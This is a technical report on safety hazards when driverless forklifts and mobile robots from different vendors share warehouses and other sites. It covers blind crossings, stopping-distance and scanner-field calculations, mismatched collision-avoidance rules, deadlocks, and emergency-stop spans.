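# Safety When Robots from Different Vendors Share a Site: Local Observations and Missing Hazard Information

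## Robots from several vendors on one site

Mobile robots carry pallets, parts, linen and crushed rock around warehouses, factories, hospitals and quarries. Automated guided vehicles follow fixed paths, while autonomous mobile robots find their own way around obstacles. Many sites use robots from more than one vendor, meaning the company that makes a robot and controls its software. Each vendor usually designs and assesses its robot as a single product, and the robot acts mainly on data from its own sensors. Two such robots can both work exactly as intended and still put a person in danger when they meet. Sometimes one of the robots or vendors already had the information that would have prevented the danger.

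### Why sites mix vendors, and how many do

Buyers mix vendors largely because no vendor makes everything they need. AIAutomation, which combines robots for factories, told Andersson (2025) in an interview for *AGV & AMR Robotics 2025* that it works with nearly 20 vendors and had yet to find one whose range covered every job between incoming and outgoing goods. Andersson's firm tracks more than 600 vendors. Buyers also dislike depending on a single supplier, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) gives as a reason for the spread of common interfaces between robots and the software that directs them.

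The best recent figure for mixed fleets is one company's estimate. AIAutomation told Andersson that perhaps four or five of every ten of its projects involve several vendors. AIAutomation's business is combining robots, which attracts such projects, so the share across the whole market is probably lower. Andersson adds that mixed fleets are growing but are still found mostly among more advanced users. In *Supply Chain Customers Not Loyal to One Mobile Robot Brand or Type*, Sharma reports an older survey of 300 buyers and users, who used 3.4 brands of mobile robot on average but preferred to keep to one brand within a building. A company can therefore own robots from four vendors without using robots from different vendors in the same building. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that market fragmentation will lead most companies to use more than one type of robot, but this covers types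 rather than vendors.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

The integrator combines the different vendors' robots into a working installation. The site operator is the organisation that runs the site. Fleet control, which some vendors call a fleet manager, is software that assigns tasks and routes to a group of robots.

| | Can normally see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | What its own robots sense and log; their design and known faults | The robot's sensors, software and speed limits |
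| Integrator | Each vendor's documents and interfaces; the site during installation | Which machines work together, where they drive, how they connect to doors, lifts and conveyors |
| Site operator | The whole floor, including people and manual trucks | Layout, working rules, training, what to buy |
| Fleet control | Whatever the robots report to it | Jobs, destinations and routes |

The roles overlap. NAiSE, which sells software for mixed fleets, told Andersson that in most of its cases the customer is also the integrator, and that customers often do not understand this. A consultant in the same interviews said that a site's safety officers usually know stationary machines but rarely mobile ones, so they may not be ready for the job either.

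The information fleet control receives depends on how it connects to the robots. In one arrangement, a single program commands every robot directly through a shared interface. KIT's *VDA 5050 in Logistics Operations* explains how one such interface, the German VDA 5050, sets the content of the orders sent to the robots and the feedback they return. In another arrangement, each vendor's fleet control stays in place, and a program above them sends out missions and tracks their progress. This program receives only the information that each vendor's software passes on.

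Even a control program with a direct link to a robot does not steer it. According to the robot maker Innok Robotics, the control system usually assigns jobs, destinations and logical routes, while the vehicle handles local driving and obstacle avoidance. Fleet control can therefore send a robot to the far end of an aisle without any record that the robot is about to swing left around a dropped carton.

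### What makes a mixed fleet a system-of-systems

Systems engineers call an arrangement like this a system-of-systems, meaning a set of machines that work independently and have separate managers but together produce behaviour that none produces alone. Each machine or fleet with its own builder and manager is called a constituent system.

The standard definition of a system-of-systems rests on two tests from Maier (1998), *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*. Operational independence means that each part can still do useful work for its owner when separated from the others. Managerial independence means that the owners acquire the parts separately and actually run them, at least partly, for purposes other than those of the whole. Neither complexity nor the distance between the parts matters to the definition. Maier's example is an air-defence network of radars, missile batteries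 and command centres. It is a system-of-systems if no single authority buys or commands it, but not if one body buys and runs the whole network and removes whatever would let the parts work alone.

A warehouse might have forklifts from one vendor and cart-carrying robots from another. If either fleet is switched off, the other still moves goods, so the fleets easily meet the operational test. The managerial test takes more argument, because one site operator probably paid for both fleets and may direct both from the same screen. But the site operator does not control the software. Each vendor decides when to update its robots and what to change, with its own product and other customers in mind. That seems enough to satisfy Maier's "at least in part". It also fits Sommerville's plainer reading, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, that managerial independence means separate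 organisations manage the parts under their own policies and rules.

A fleet that one vendor supplies together with its controller fits less well, even if it has just as many vehicles. One company designs, tests and updates the vehicles and controller together, and a vehicle may have nothing to do without its controller. Mobile robots were usually supplied this way, but they no longer form "an inseparable unit" with their fleet control, according to KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?*.

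IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists four types of systems of systems by the strength of their central authority. They range from directed, where a centre manages parts that keep some independence, to virtual, where there is no centre. A warehouse under common fleet control is nearer the directed type, while delivery robots from rival companies that meet on a pavement are close to virtual.

The label matters in practice because, as Maier warns, developers who mistake a system-of-systems for an ordinary system overestimate their control over how it evolves, and so fail to secure properties that the whole depends on. For example, an integrator might test vendor A's forklift against vendor B's robot, find that they pass each other safely, and conclude that no further testing is needed. If B then updates its software, the test result may no longer hold, even though nothing on A's side has changed.

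### Hazard, hazardous situation, harm

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard that engineers know as ISO 12100, supplies the basic vocabulary. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. (The German standards body took comments on a draft revision until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).)

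The three terms form a chain in which exposure links the hazard to the person. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, say that exposure requires conditions of space, time and cause that bring the person within the hazard's reach. A loaded forklift is a hazard whenever it is moving. It creates a hazardous situation when somebody walks into its path, and causes harm if it hits them. If two robots collide in an empty aisle, they cause no harm in this sense, because ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property. But a load shaken loose by the collision is a hazard to whoever comes to clear up.

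An interaction hazard is a hazard that arises from how machines act on one another, even when each works as specified. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, who studied an automated quarry at Volvo Construction Equipment, write in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* that interactions can create hazards even after a thorough analysis of every machine. For example, one machine may go into repair mode for internal reasons and stop providing its position while the others assume it is still doing so. A sender and a receiver may also interpret the same signal differently.

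Existing practice makes this easy to miss. According to a summary of a related University of York research project, *Safety assurance of cooperating construction equipment in semi-automated sites (SUCCESS)*, current safety standards and processes concentrate on single machines. The ISO 12100 definition of a machine includes a group of machines if they are arranged and controlled to function "as an integral whole". Robots from two vendors that merely share an aisle do not fit this definition well, because it assumes common control over the group, and a system-of-systems lacks at least part of that control.

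### The crossing

The example from here on is a warehouse junction where two aisles meet at a right angle. Tall racking fills the corners, so nobody in one aisle can see into the other until they are almost at the junction.

A driverless forklift from vendor A travels along the main aisle, carrying a pallet. A smaller mobile robot from vendor B approaches the same junction from a side aisle. A person is walking ahead of B's robot in the same direction, a few steps from the junction. B's robot detects the person. The forklift cannot, because racking blocks its sensors, and the aisle in front of it is clear. Each robot gets its jobs from its own vendor's fleet control program, and the two programs are not connected.

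So B's robot slows down behind the person, and the forklift keeps going. Both responses are correct given what each machine has detected. B's robot has made a local observation, meaning one from its own sensors, and does not pass it to other vendors' machines.

A forklift could hit a pedestrian at a blind corner even without B on the site, and sites have long used mirrors, markings and speed limits to reduce that risk. With B there, one machine can see the pedestrian early enough for a warning to be useful. But the machines can also affect each other through the pedestrian, who may hear a robot coming up behind, hurry forward to get out of its way, and step in front of the forklift. This is an interaction hazard, which neither vendor would find by testing its own robot.

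### Four kinds of hazard information

Hazard information is knowledge relevant to harm. There are four kinds, which different parties hold and which go out of date at very different speeds.

Knowledge of the surroundings covers where people and obstacles are. Machines with a clear line of sight get it first, and at the crossing only B's robot has one. Andrew Singletary, who runs the robot-safety company 3Laws, describes the same limit in TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces*. When a person is on one side of a facility, nearby machines may be the only ones that detect them, and without communication the information stays with those machines. Singletary is promoting a framework for such communication, so he has a stake in the claim, but the layout of the crossing supports it. This knowledge also goes out of date fastest. A pedestrian's position from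 a few seconds ago may be worse than no information if a forklift treats it as current.

A machine's state is whether it is running normally, carrying a load, under manual control, in repair mode or faulty. The robot and its vendor's software have all of this information. Fleet control has the part that the robot reports, and the VDA 5050 interface, published by the German car industry's association, defines a set of error types and operating modes for these reports (VDA, 2025). The other vendor's robot normally has none of this information. If the forklift's brakes were wearing out, vendor A might be able to tell from its logs, but vendor B's robot would have no signal to give the forklift more room.

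A robot's intention is what it will do next, and no single party outside the robot has all of that information. Fleet control has the job and the planned route, but the robot computes its actual path, and whether it will slow, wait or steer round something, only moments ahead. Position and speed are a poor substitute, because a robot standing still at a junction might be yielding, loading or broken down. Singletary gives the example of a robot working in a pharmaceutical plant when another needs to get past. If the first could signal whether it would move soon, the other could wait or take another route. Vendors have a commercial reason to disclose little about intention, since the logic that produces these decisions is part of what they sell. Singletary proposes sharing the robot's aim while keeping the algorithm private.

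Information about past incidents stays useful for years, longer than the other kinds. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) explains that ISO 12100 lists accident history among the factors for estimating risk. A vendor may hear from many customers about problems with its own robots, and a site operator may hear about problems with any vendor's robots in its own building, but neither is well placed to learn how vendor A's forklifts and vendor B's robots interact at other sites. Suppose the forklift clears the crossing a moment before the pedestrian steps out. Vendor A's log would show an ordinary trip, and vendor B's would show a robot that slowed for a person, as it should. Unless the pedestrian reports the near miss, the site operator would have no record of it.

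## What one robot can see and how quickly it can stop

The forklift at the crossing relies on its own sensors to stop for the pedestrian. On most driverless trucks, a safety laser scanner triggers the stop. It sweeps a beam across a flat plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. An installer marks out a zone of that plane ahead of the vehicle, called the protective field. Anything that appears inside the field triggers an automatic halt, called a protective stop. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, from the mobile robot maker MiR, gives typical settings. The robot stops for objects wider than about 70 mm, switches to larger fields as it speeds up, and stays stopped until the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

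### From detection to standstill

A robot keeps moving for a while after something enters its protective field. The scanner needs time to register the object, and the vehicle's controller needs time to react to the scanner's signal. The robot covers ground at full speed during both delays, and only then do the brakes begin to slow it. The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the total reaction time and a the deceleration. For a robot at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the reaction takes 0.60 m and the braking 1.33 m, or 1.93 m in all. At 1 m/s the total is only 0.63 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

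A robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.2 m for every extra tenth of a second it takes to react, which is a good reason to have the robot itself decide when to stop. In Control Engineering's *Integrated and distributed safety for motion control*, Andy Sklierenko of the motor maker Moons' argues that a stop command routed through a central controller may come too late to prevent an injury. Moons' sells the alternative to central control, but the distance calculation supports his argument.

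The protective field has to be longer than the stopping distance, because measurements have errors and brakes wear. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025), which covers a widely used type of device, adds 100 mm for general error, 200 mm if there are reflectors just behind the field, and an allowance for brake wear. It adds up to 150 mm more for vehicles that sit close to the floor, because the scanner detects a leg above the foot and the toes stick out in front. The robot above would need a field of at least 2.18 m, before any allowance for reflectors or brakes.

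A German accident-insurance institute looked at scanners on transport vehicles and found that users often ignored the manufacturers' extra distances or poorly understood how the scanners worked, according to DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015). The summary gives no count.

In the open, sensors can usually detect people far enough away for a robot to stop in time. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that stops within 1.4 m, including the distance it travels while reacting. The researchers calculated that its laser sensor was guaranteed to detect the reflective strips on a safety vest up to about 3.6 m away. In tests with pedestrians, detection began to drop off at roughly that distance. That range is more than twice the vehicle's stopping distance, but it requires a clear line of sight between the sensor and the vest.

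### What the scanner misses

Racking is the most obvious obstruction to a robot's view. According to SICK's manual, the scanner cannot monitor areas in the shadow of an obstacle, and installers must add other protection where those areas pose a risk.

The scanner also measures at only one height. On vehicles, SICK limits the scan plane to 200 mm above the floor so that the scanner can detect somebody lying down. A raised fork or the end of a long load can pass above that plane undetected. MiR's *General safety precautions* lists things its robot cannot reliably detect, including forklift forks, overhangs above the scanner, pallets below it and glass walls. The robot's 3D cameras may detect some of these, but the scanners are its only safety-rated sensors. MiR also advises customers not to leave empty forklifts where the robot operates, which is hard to follow on a site where the other vendor's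 robots are forklifts.

Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, tested whether an automated guided vehicle could detect overhanging objects at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They hung a black plate over the vehicle's path and moved a mock fork into the path. Both objects were above the plane of the vehicle's horizontal safety scanner, which was 10 cm from the floor. A second scanner, mounted vertically, detected both, and the vehicle stopped before touching them. But the plate had to be in line with the vertical scanner, and the researchers warned that it might not be in a real plant.

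A scanner also measures where objects are, and a basic protective field does not account for their movement. By SICK's formula, a robot 1 m wide needs a field about 1.5 m wide, so a second robot coming from the side stays outside the field until its front is about 25 cm from the first robot's path. The navigation software may have tracked the second robot for longer, but this software is not normally built to be as reliable as the safety system.

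The field's length also depends on how people are assumed to move. SICK's formula for vehicles uses only the vehicle's speed because it assumes that a person who recognises the danger will stand still. For fixed machines, the same manual assumes that the person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that when the machine moves as well, the closing speed is the sum of the two speeds. The robot in the example takes 1.63 s to stop from 2 m/s, and someone walking towards it would cover 2.6 m in that time. A field that allowed for this would have to be over 4.5 m long, about twice what SICK's formula gives. SICK adds that preventing collisions between vehicles may require different assumptions.

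### What ISO 3691-4 requires

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. The current edition (ISO, 2023) defines the detection equipment as a "system to detect persons in the path of a truck", and the path as the area that the truck and its load sweep.

*ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, quotes the core rule from the previous edition, which is that the truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. An older European standard required only a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck, but manufacturers now have to show that detection and braking work together. Both are safety functions, meaning that their failure can raise risk, so they must meet a stated level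 of reliability. Here that level is "d", the second highest of five.

The word "stationary" matters because TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck, or step sideways into its path, as outside the standard's scope. That would include the pedestrian at the crossing.

The standard has a clause on detecting persons in the path but no corresponding clause on detecting other vehicles. A scanner will still react to another robot's chassis in its field, much as it would to a person's leg, but the standard defines the required stop in terms of a person standing still. This gap matters less within one fleet, because the control software plans routes that keep the trucks apart. ISO mentions traffic control as one possible component of a driverless truck system. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) rely on such planning in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*. Their proof that robots can safely detour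 around a closed-off area assumes that the original routes were free of collisions. If two vendors' control programs are not connected, they have no shared set of routes to which that assumption could apply.

The standard's main speed rule also doesn't seem to depend on how far a truck can see. A table that TÜV Rheinland reproduces in part allows full rated speed when detection is active and there is more than 0.5 m of clearance on both sides and ahead. When detection is switched off, as for docking, the limit is 0.3 m/s. A robot 1 m wide in the middle of a 3 m aisle has 1 m on each side, which is enough side clearance for full speed.

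The American standard, B56.5, is more explicit about obstacles that appear suddenly. Its 2010 revision said that nobody can expect the brakes to work as designed if an object, such as a pedestrian stepping out, suddenly appears within the stopping distance. The standard's detection tests use three objects that, according to ASTM (2022), represent a torso lying down, a standing leg and flat objects. NIST describes the leg as a cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm tall.

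Bostelman and colleagues used that cylinder to test the case the exception covers. When the cylinder stood still in the path, their vehicle always stopped before reaching it. They then pushed the cylinder into the path when the vehicle was 1 m away, well inside its 2 m stop zone. They had chosen that distance so that a vehicle travelling at 1 m/s would hit the cylinder. Their measure of deceleration distance averaged 0.72 m when an emergency stop left the vehicle to coast, and 0.23 m when the controller braked actively. In runs at about 1.2 m/s, the improvement from active braking was only 22%, and the vehicle continued at full speed for some time before it slowed. The researchers suspected a mechanical lag, a software decision to brake later, or both. A designer who uses a single fixed reaction time in the stopping formula would miss this delay.

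ASTM later turned the method into a standard test. Its *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* is based on the premise that a vehicle that stays on its path will hit an obstacle that appears inside the stop zone. In that case, early detection can only reduce the speed of the impact.

### Two robots at a blind crossing

Suppose two identical robots approach the junction at the same speed and from the same distance, along 3 m wide aisles that meet at right angles. Each robot is 1.5 m long and 1 m wide, drives along the middle of its aisle and has its sensor at its centre.

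The corner of the racking is 1.5 m from the middle of each aisle. The two sensors first have a clear line of sight past that corner when both are 3 m from the centre of the crossing. At that moment each robot's front is 2.25 m from the centre. The other robot's path begins 0.5 m before the centre, so each robot has 1.75 m to stop.

At 2 m/s, each robot needs 1.93 m to stop but has only 1.75 m, so the robots collide, each still moving at about 0.7 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, each needs 1.20 m and stops with 0.55 m to spare. The highest speed at which they avoid a collision is just under 1.9 m/s.

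These results depend on when the robots start to brake. The calculation counts a robot as seen when its centre comes into view, but its front corner becomes visible about 0.6 m earlier. Robots that braked as soon as any part of the other came into view could stop even from 2 m/s. Robots that relied on the basic protective field could stop only from about 0.5 m/s or less, because neither enters the other's field until each has 0.25 m left.

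A slightly earlier warning would be enough. At 2 m/s the robots need another 0.18 m to stop, and a tenth of a second's extra notice gives them 0.2 m. With a full extra second, they have 3.75 m of room and neither has to stop. One can slow to a little under 1 m/s while the other gets through at full speed before the first arrives. They would have to agree on which one slows, and any delay in the message would shorten the notice.

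### Driving slowly enough

Robots might not need warnings if they always drove slowly enough to stop for whatever might be hidden. An experiment gives this some support, but only for stationary obstacles. In *Regulated Pure Pursuit for Robot Path Tracking* (2023), researchers sent a robot around a sharp blind corner and placed an obstacle on the far side only after the robot had crossed a line on the approach. They ran three path-following methods ten times each, all with the same on-board collision check. The check was enough to prevent collisions at the speeds of service robots, and the method that also slows down in turns reduced the risk further.

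*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a small robot approached a model junction with its view blocked and three other robots present. Using only local sensing, it drove safely by slowing to 0.28 m/s until it could see, then speeding up.

How much time a robot loses by slowing down depends mainly on how fast it can regain its speed. For the MiR250, which carries up to 250 kg, MiR (2024) lists a top speed of 2.0 m/s and an acceleration limit of 0.3 m/s² at full load. The table applies that limit to both slowing down and speeding up, and assumes that the robot reaches the lower speed just as the other aisle comes into view, finds it empty and accelerates at once. The stopping distances are based on the harder braking in the crossing example.

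| Speed when the other aisle comes into view | Stopping distance | Left over from 1.75 m | Time lost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.93 m | none; the robots collide | 0 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.55 m | 0.4 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.12 m | 1.7 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 1.52 m | 3.8 s |

A 100 m trip at 2 m/s takes 50 s. With five well-spaced blind crossings, it takes about 52 s if the robot slows to 1.5 m/s at each, and about 69 s if it slows to 0.5 m/s. The actual delays are probably longer, because MiR says the robot needs at least 9.5 m to reach top speed, whereas steady acceleration at the stated limit would take 6.7 m.

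So the reply looks good for two robots like these, since slowing to 1.5 m/s adds only about 4% to the trip time. Slowing enough to avoid hitting people adds much more. Someone walking close to the racking comes into view just before stepping out of the side aisle, when they are 1 m from the edge of the robot's path. At 1.6 m/s they cover that metre in 0.63 s. To stop within that time, the robot can be travelling at no more than about 0.5 m/s, which adds more than a third to the trip time. Few site operators would accept slowing that much at every corner, and under SICK's assumption that people stand still, they don't have to.

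*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) measured the same trade-off for vehicles turning left at a junction where another vehicle blocked the view. A vehicle that allowed for hidden traffic waited for its view to clear and arrived 3.8 s later than one with full knowledge of the scene. A vehicle that ignored the possibility of hidden traffic slowed but did not stop, at greater risk and with harsher acceleration. Full knowledge therefore saved about 3.8 s at that junction when the road turned out to be clear.

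A speed calculated to be safe at a corner may also stop being safe if the corner changes. If a worker leaves pallets sticking half a metre into one aisle at the corner, the robots first see each other 2.5 m from the centre instead of 3 m. That leaves 1.25 m for a stop that takes 1.20 m.

Mixed sites pose a harder problem because limiting the speed of one vendor's robot does not protect it from another vendor's faster robot. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s must start braking by the time it is 2.45 m from the centre of the crossing to stop in time. At that point, the racking still hides a robot 3.9 m away in the other aisle, which has 2.65 m left before their paths meet. The second robot can stop within that distance from 2 m/s, but from 2.5 m/s it needs 2.83 m.

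## How responses that are safe alone become unsafe together

Two vendors' robots can differ in more than speed. They may also follow different rules for steering around each other, stop where they trap each other, or respond to different emergency stop buttons.

### When each robot makes half the correction

Many avoidance programs work by choosing a velocity for the robot. Suppose robot A knows the position and velocity of robot B. If B keeps its current velocity, some of A's possible velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds. Engineers call this set a velocity obstacle, and A avoids a collision by choosing a velocity outside it.

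If both robots do this at the same moment, they overcorrect. Each swerves far enough for the two of them, finds its original course free again and goes back to it, which puts them on a collision course once more. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, removes this wobble by splitting the work. Let u be the smallest change that would take the robots' relative velocity out of the velocity obstacle. Robot A changes its own velocity by u/2, and B changes its velocity by u/2 in the opposite direction. The relative velocity therefore changes by

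u/2 − (−u/2) = u

which is just enough. A robot with several neighbours works out one such limit for each of them, then takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it wanted.

This works without messages between the robots, but only if both follow the same rule. If B is a guided vehicle that keeps to a fixed line, only A adjusts, so the relative velocity changes by u/2 instead of the required u, and the two still collide.

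In a simplified example of how the shortfall develops, the robots need 1 m of sideways clearance, have none, and will meet in 1.5 s. Robot A replans every half second and makes half of the remaining correction each time.

| Time left | Clearance still missing | A's correction | A's sideways speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.33 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.58 m/s |
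| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 0 s | 0.125 m | none; the robots touch | |

After three cycles, A is still 12.5 cm short of clearing B. A would have cleared B by holding a steady sideways speed of 0.67 m/s from the start, and it is now moving faster than that.

The missing clearance after n cycles is (1/2)ⁿ metres, so a robot that replans ten times a second reduces it to less than a millimetre within one second. Half-corrections are harmless if the robot has time for many of them and can turn as quickly as its software commands. They become dangerous when the other machine appears late, as at a blind corner, or when the robot is a loaded forklift, which has to steer because it cannot move sideways.

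A vendor could build in a margin. If A aimed for 1.15 m, it would have just over the 1 m it needs after three cycles. A could also make the whole correction itself, but whether that helps depends on what B does.

| A's share | B's share | Clearance after one cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 1 m | Enough |
| Half | None | 0.5 m | Too little; A must keep correcting |
| All | None | 1 m | Enough |
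| All | All | 2 m | Too much; both may swing back |
| None | None | 0 m | Collision |

So A's best share depends on B's, which B's vendor may not disclose.

Robots from two vendors can conflict even if both use ORCA. Suppose robot A is set to keep 1 m of clearance and robot B 0.6 m. In the first cycle, A contributes 0.5 m and B 0.3 m, for a total of 0.8 m. In each of the next three cycles, A is 0.2 m short and adds half of that, while B has 0.2 m to spare and gives half of it back, because ORCA lets a robot return towards its preferred course when there is room. The clearance therefore stays at 0.8 m while B's contribution shrinks to zero. The clearance starts to grow again only after that, and A ends up making the whole correction.

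Other vendors' robots may instead use a potential field, a common method described in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025). The software treats every obstacle as a source of repulsion that gets stronger as the robot gets closer. Near several obstacles, the robot can start to oscillate. An ORCA robot next to it would keep calculating from a velocity that the oscillating robot is about to change.

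### Passing on opposite sides

Robots also need a shared rule for which side to pass on. Suppose two robots, each 1 m wide, approach each other along the middle of a 3 m aisle. Vendor A's robots pass on the right, so its robot, heading north, moves half a metre east. Vendor B's robots pass on the left, so its robot, heading south, also moves half a metre east. The two are still facing each other, though each move would have worked if the other robot had come from the same vendor.

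Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, but they usually sort it out within a step or two. Two robots that follow fixed rules may stay stuck. If both are programmed to try the other side after a failed attempt, and both wait equally long before trying, they will block each other again. A random wait or an agreed order of priority would usually separate them, but a robot cannot rely on another vendor's robot having either.

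Protective fields may not prevent a collision between two robots driving at each other. The robot in the earlier stopping example needed a field of about 2.18 m at 2 m/s, assuming the person in its path was standing still. Two such robots approaching head-on close that distance twice as fast. Each has only 1.09 m left when its scanner reacts, and hits the other at about 1.6 m/s. The navigation software will probably have slowed them before then, in which case they stop nose to nose and block each other.

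### Robots that trap each other

If two robots make protective stops inside each other's fields, neither field will clear and neither robot will move again, even though both worked as designed. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) list warehouse robots that each behave correctly but deadlock as a group as an example of what they call emergent harm. Their classification is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, though the mechanism is easy to reconstruct.

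A deadlock is a closed loop of robots, each waiting for the next. In the smallest case, two robots wait for each other. Longer loops form around junctions. For example, A's forklift stands in the crossing and waits for B's robot to leave the next aisle, B's robot waits for a second forklift, that forklift waits for a second B robot, and the second B robot waits for the crossing to clear. Fleet control can find such a loop by listing which robot is waiting for which, then order one of them to back out.

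Two unconnected control programs cannot do this reliably, because each has only part of the list. Vendor A's program records two forklifts waiting for obstacles it cannot identify, and vendor B's program records the same for its own two robots. Neither list contains a loop, so neither program can distinguish the situation from a busy junction. One program might order a robot back after a timeout, which will often work but could also send the robot into the path of a third vehicle.

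Even a stop that clears by itself can spread. Suppose ten robots are queued, and each must wait until the one ahead has moved half a metre and its own field has then been clear for two seconds. At an acceleration of 0.3 m/s², the half metre takes 1.8 s, so each robot starts about 3.8 s after the one in front, and the tenth starts about 34 s after the first. If the queue reaches back through another junction, it also holds up traffic unrelated to the original stop.

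Restart rules can make this worse. *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, from the industry federation IFR, reports that the US standards for guided vehicles and industrial robots had different requirements for restarting after a protective stop. This caused trouble for machines that combine a mobile base with a robot arm, because it was unclear which standard prevailed. On a site with robots from different vendors, a robot that restarts by itself could similarly queue behind one that waits for someone to press a button.

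Sudden braking is a more direct danger to whatever is following. Another robot should be able to stop if its protective field is long enough and its scanner can detect the machine in front, but a forklift driver has no such field. If a driver follows a robot at 2 m/s, needs 1.5 s to react and brakes at the same rate as the robot, the driver needs 4.33 m to stop and the robot only 1.93 m. The driver therefore has to keep at least 2.40 m behind. The driver also cannot know that the robot is about to stop for something at ankle height that only the robot's scanner has detected.

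When vendors weigh the effects of stopping, they mostly consider their own machine. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method for robots that work at a fixed spot. A larger protective field causes more stops, while a smaller one requires the robot to move more slowly. The researchers record the traffic around the robot, replay it against each possible field size and count the resulting stops. They then choose the size that loses the least cycle time to stops and slow running combined. This makes sense for one machine, but for a mobile robot in a shared aisle it would leave out the effect on a forklift driver behind it, because it counts only the time the robot itself loses in stopping, restarting and accelerating.

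### When a blockage endangers people

Most blockages only cause delays, but a blockage becomes a safety problem when a stopped machine occupies space that someone needs to escape or get help. For example, a 1 m wide robot that stops in a 1.2 m doorway avoids hitting the person in front of it but blocks the exit for everyone behind it.

Road traffic provides the clearest cases. In 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. The episode shows that a stationary vehicle is not always safe, but it is not evidence of vendors clashing,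 because the cars belonged to one company and an empty battery is not a protective stop. Waymo could also see and recover its whole fleet. If two vendors' robots blocked a hospital corridor, each company might find that its own robot was correctly waiting for an obstacle.

A deadlock can also put a person on foot in an area where robots normally drive, because someone has to clear the blockage. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* describes the usual practice for dropped packages and breakdowns, which is to shut down the robots while workers remove the obstacle. If clashes between vendors cause one deadlock each working day, the site has roughly 250 extra visits of this kind a year. The danger of each visit depends on whether the shutdown covers all the robots.

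### How far an emergency stop reaches

Unlike a protective stop, an emergency stop is triggered by a person, usually by pressing a red button. ISO 13850 (2015), the standard for this function, uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that one button stops. The span must normally cover the whole machine, but ISO allows an exception where, for example, stopping all linked machinery could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily. A span can also cover part of a machine or a group of machines, and spans can overlap.

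Whoever sets the spans must consider what is visible from the button, how people would recognise a hazard, who is likely to be exposed and which hazards are nearby. If there is more than one span, people must be able to tell the spans apart and readily match each button to its hazard.

Deciding which machines an emergency stop button should stop is harder when the machines move. Unlike the machinery on a packing line, the robots near a button on a warehouse wall change by the minute. *E-Stop*, a guide from the safety sensor maker Leuze, recommends that a button should, where appropriate, stop everything in the area visible from it, and a person who presses one would reasonably expect that. But a button on vendor A's forklift may stop only that forklift, and a stop command in vendor A's fleet control may stop only vendor A's fleet.

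ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first having to think about the consequences. Working out which vendor made the approaching robot is part of that thinking. Leuze adds that a button with a limited span needs a marking, but that the standard does not clearly define how it should look.

Suppose a carton falls off a pallet at the crossing, and a worker stops vendor A's fleet to pick up the carton. One of A's forklifts halts in the crossing. Vendor B's robots are still running, and their software treats the forklift as an obstacle to drive around. The worker is kneeling on the far side of the forklift, hidden from B's scanners. Stopping the forklift has removed one moving machine, but it has also created a blind corner next to a person who probably thinks everything has stopped.

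Connecting the two fleets' stops is technically routine. Leuze describes how to do this for ordinary wired machines. Each machine needs an extra safety-rated output to signal that somebody has pressed one of its stop buttons, and an extra safety-rated input through which a central controller can stop it. The controller routes the signals to the appropriate machines. Mobile robots would have to do this by radio, and both vendors would have to provide the connections. Somebody would also have to own the controller and list which machines should receive each signal.

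European law does not clearly oblige anyone to link the stop controls of different vendors' robots. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that machines "designed to work together" have stop controls that can also stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. Like the ISO 12100 definition of a machine, that wording hardly fits two robots that only share an aisle. The regulation's section on mobile machinery exempts the travelling function from the rules on stopping. Travel has its own braking rules, but these cover only the machine itself. The regulation also requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from its intended control units. This protects vendor B's robots against stray commands, but it also means that they should ignore vendor A's stop signal unless somebody has arranged for them to accept it.

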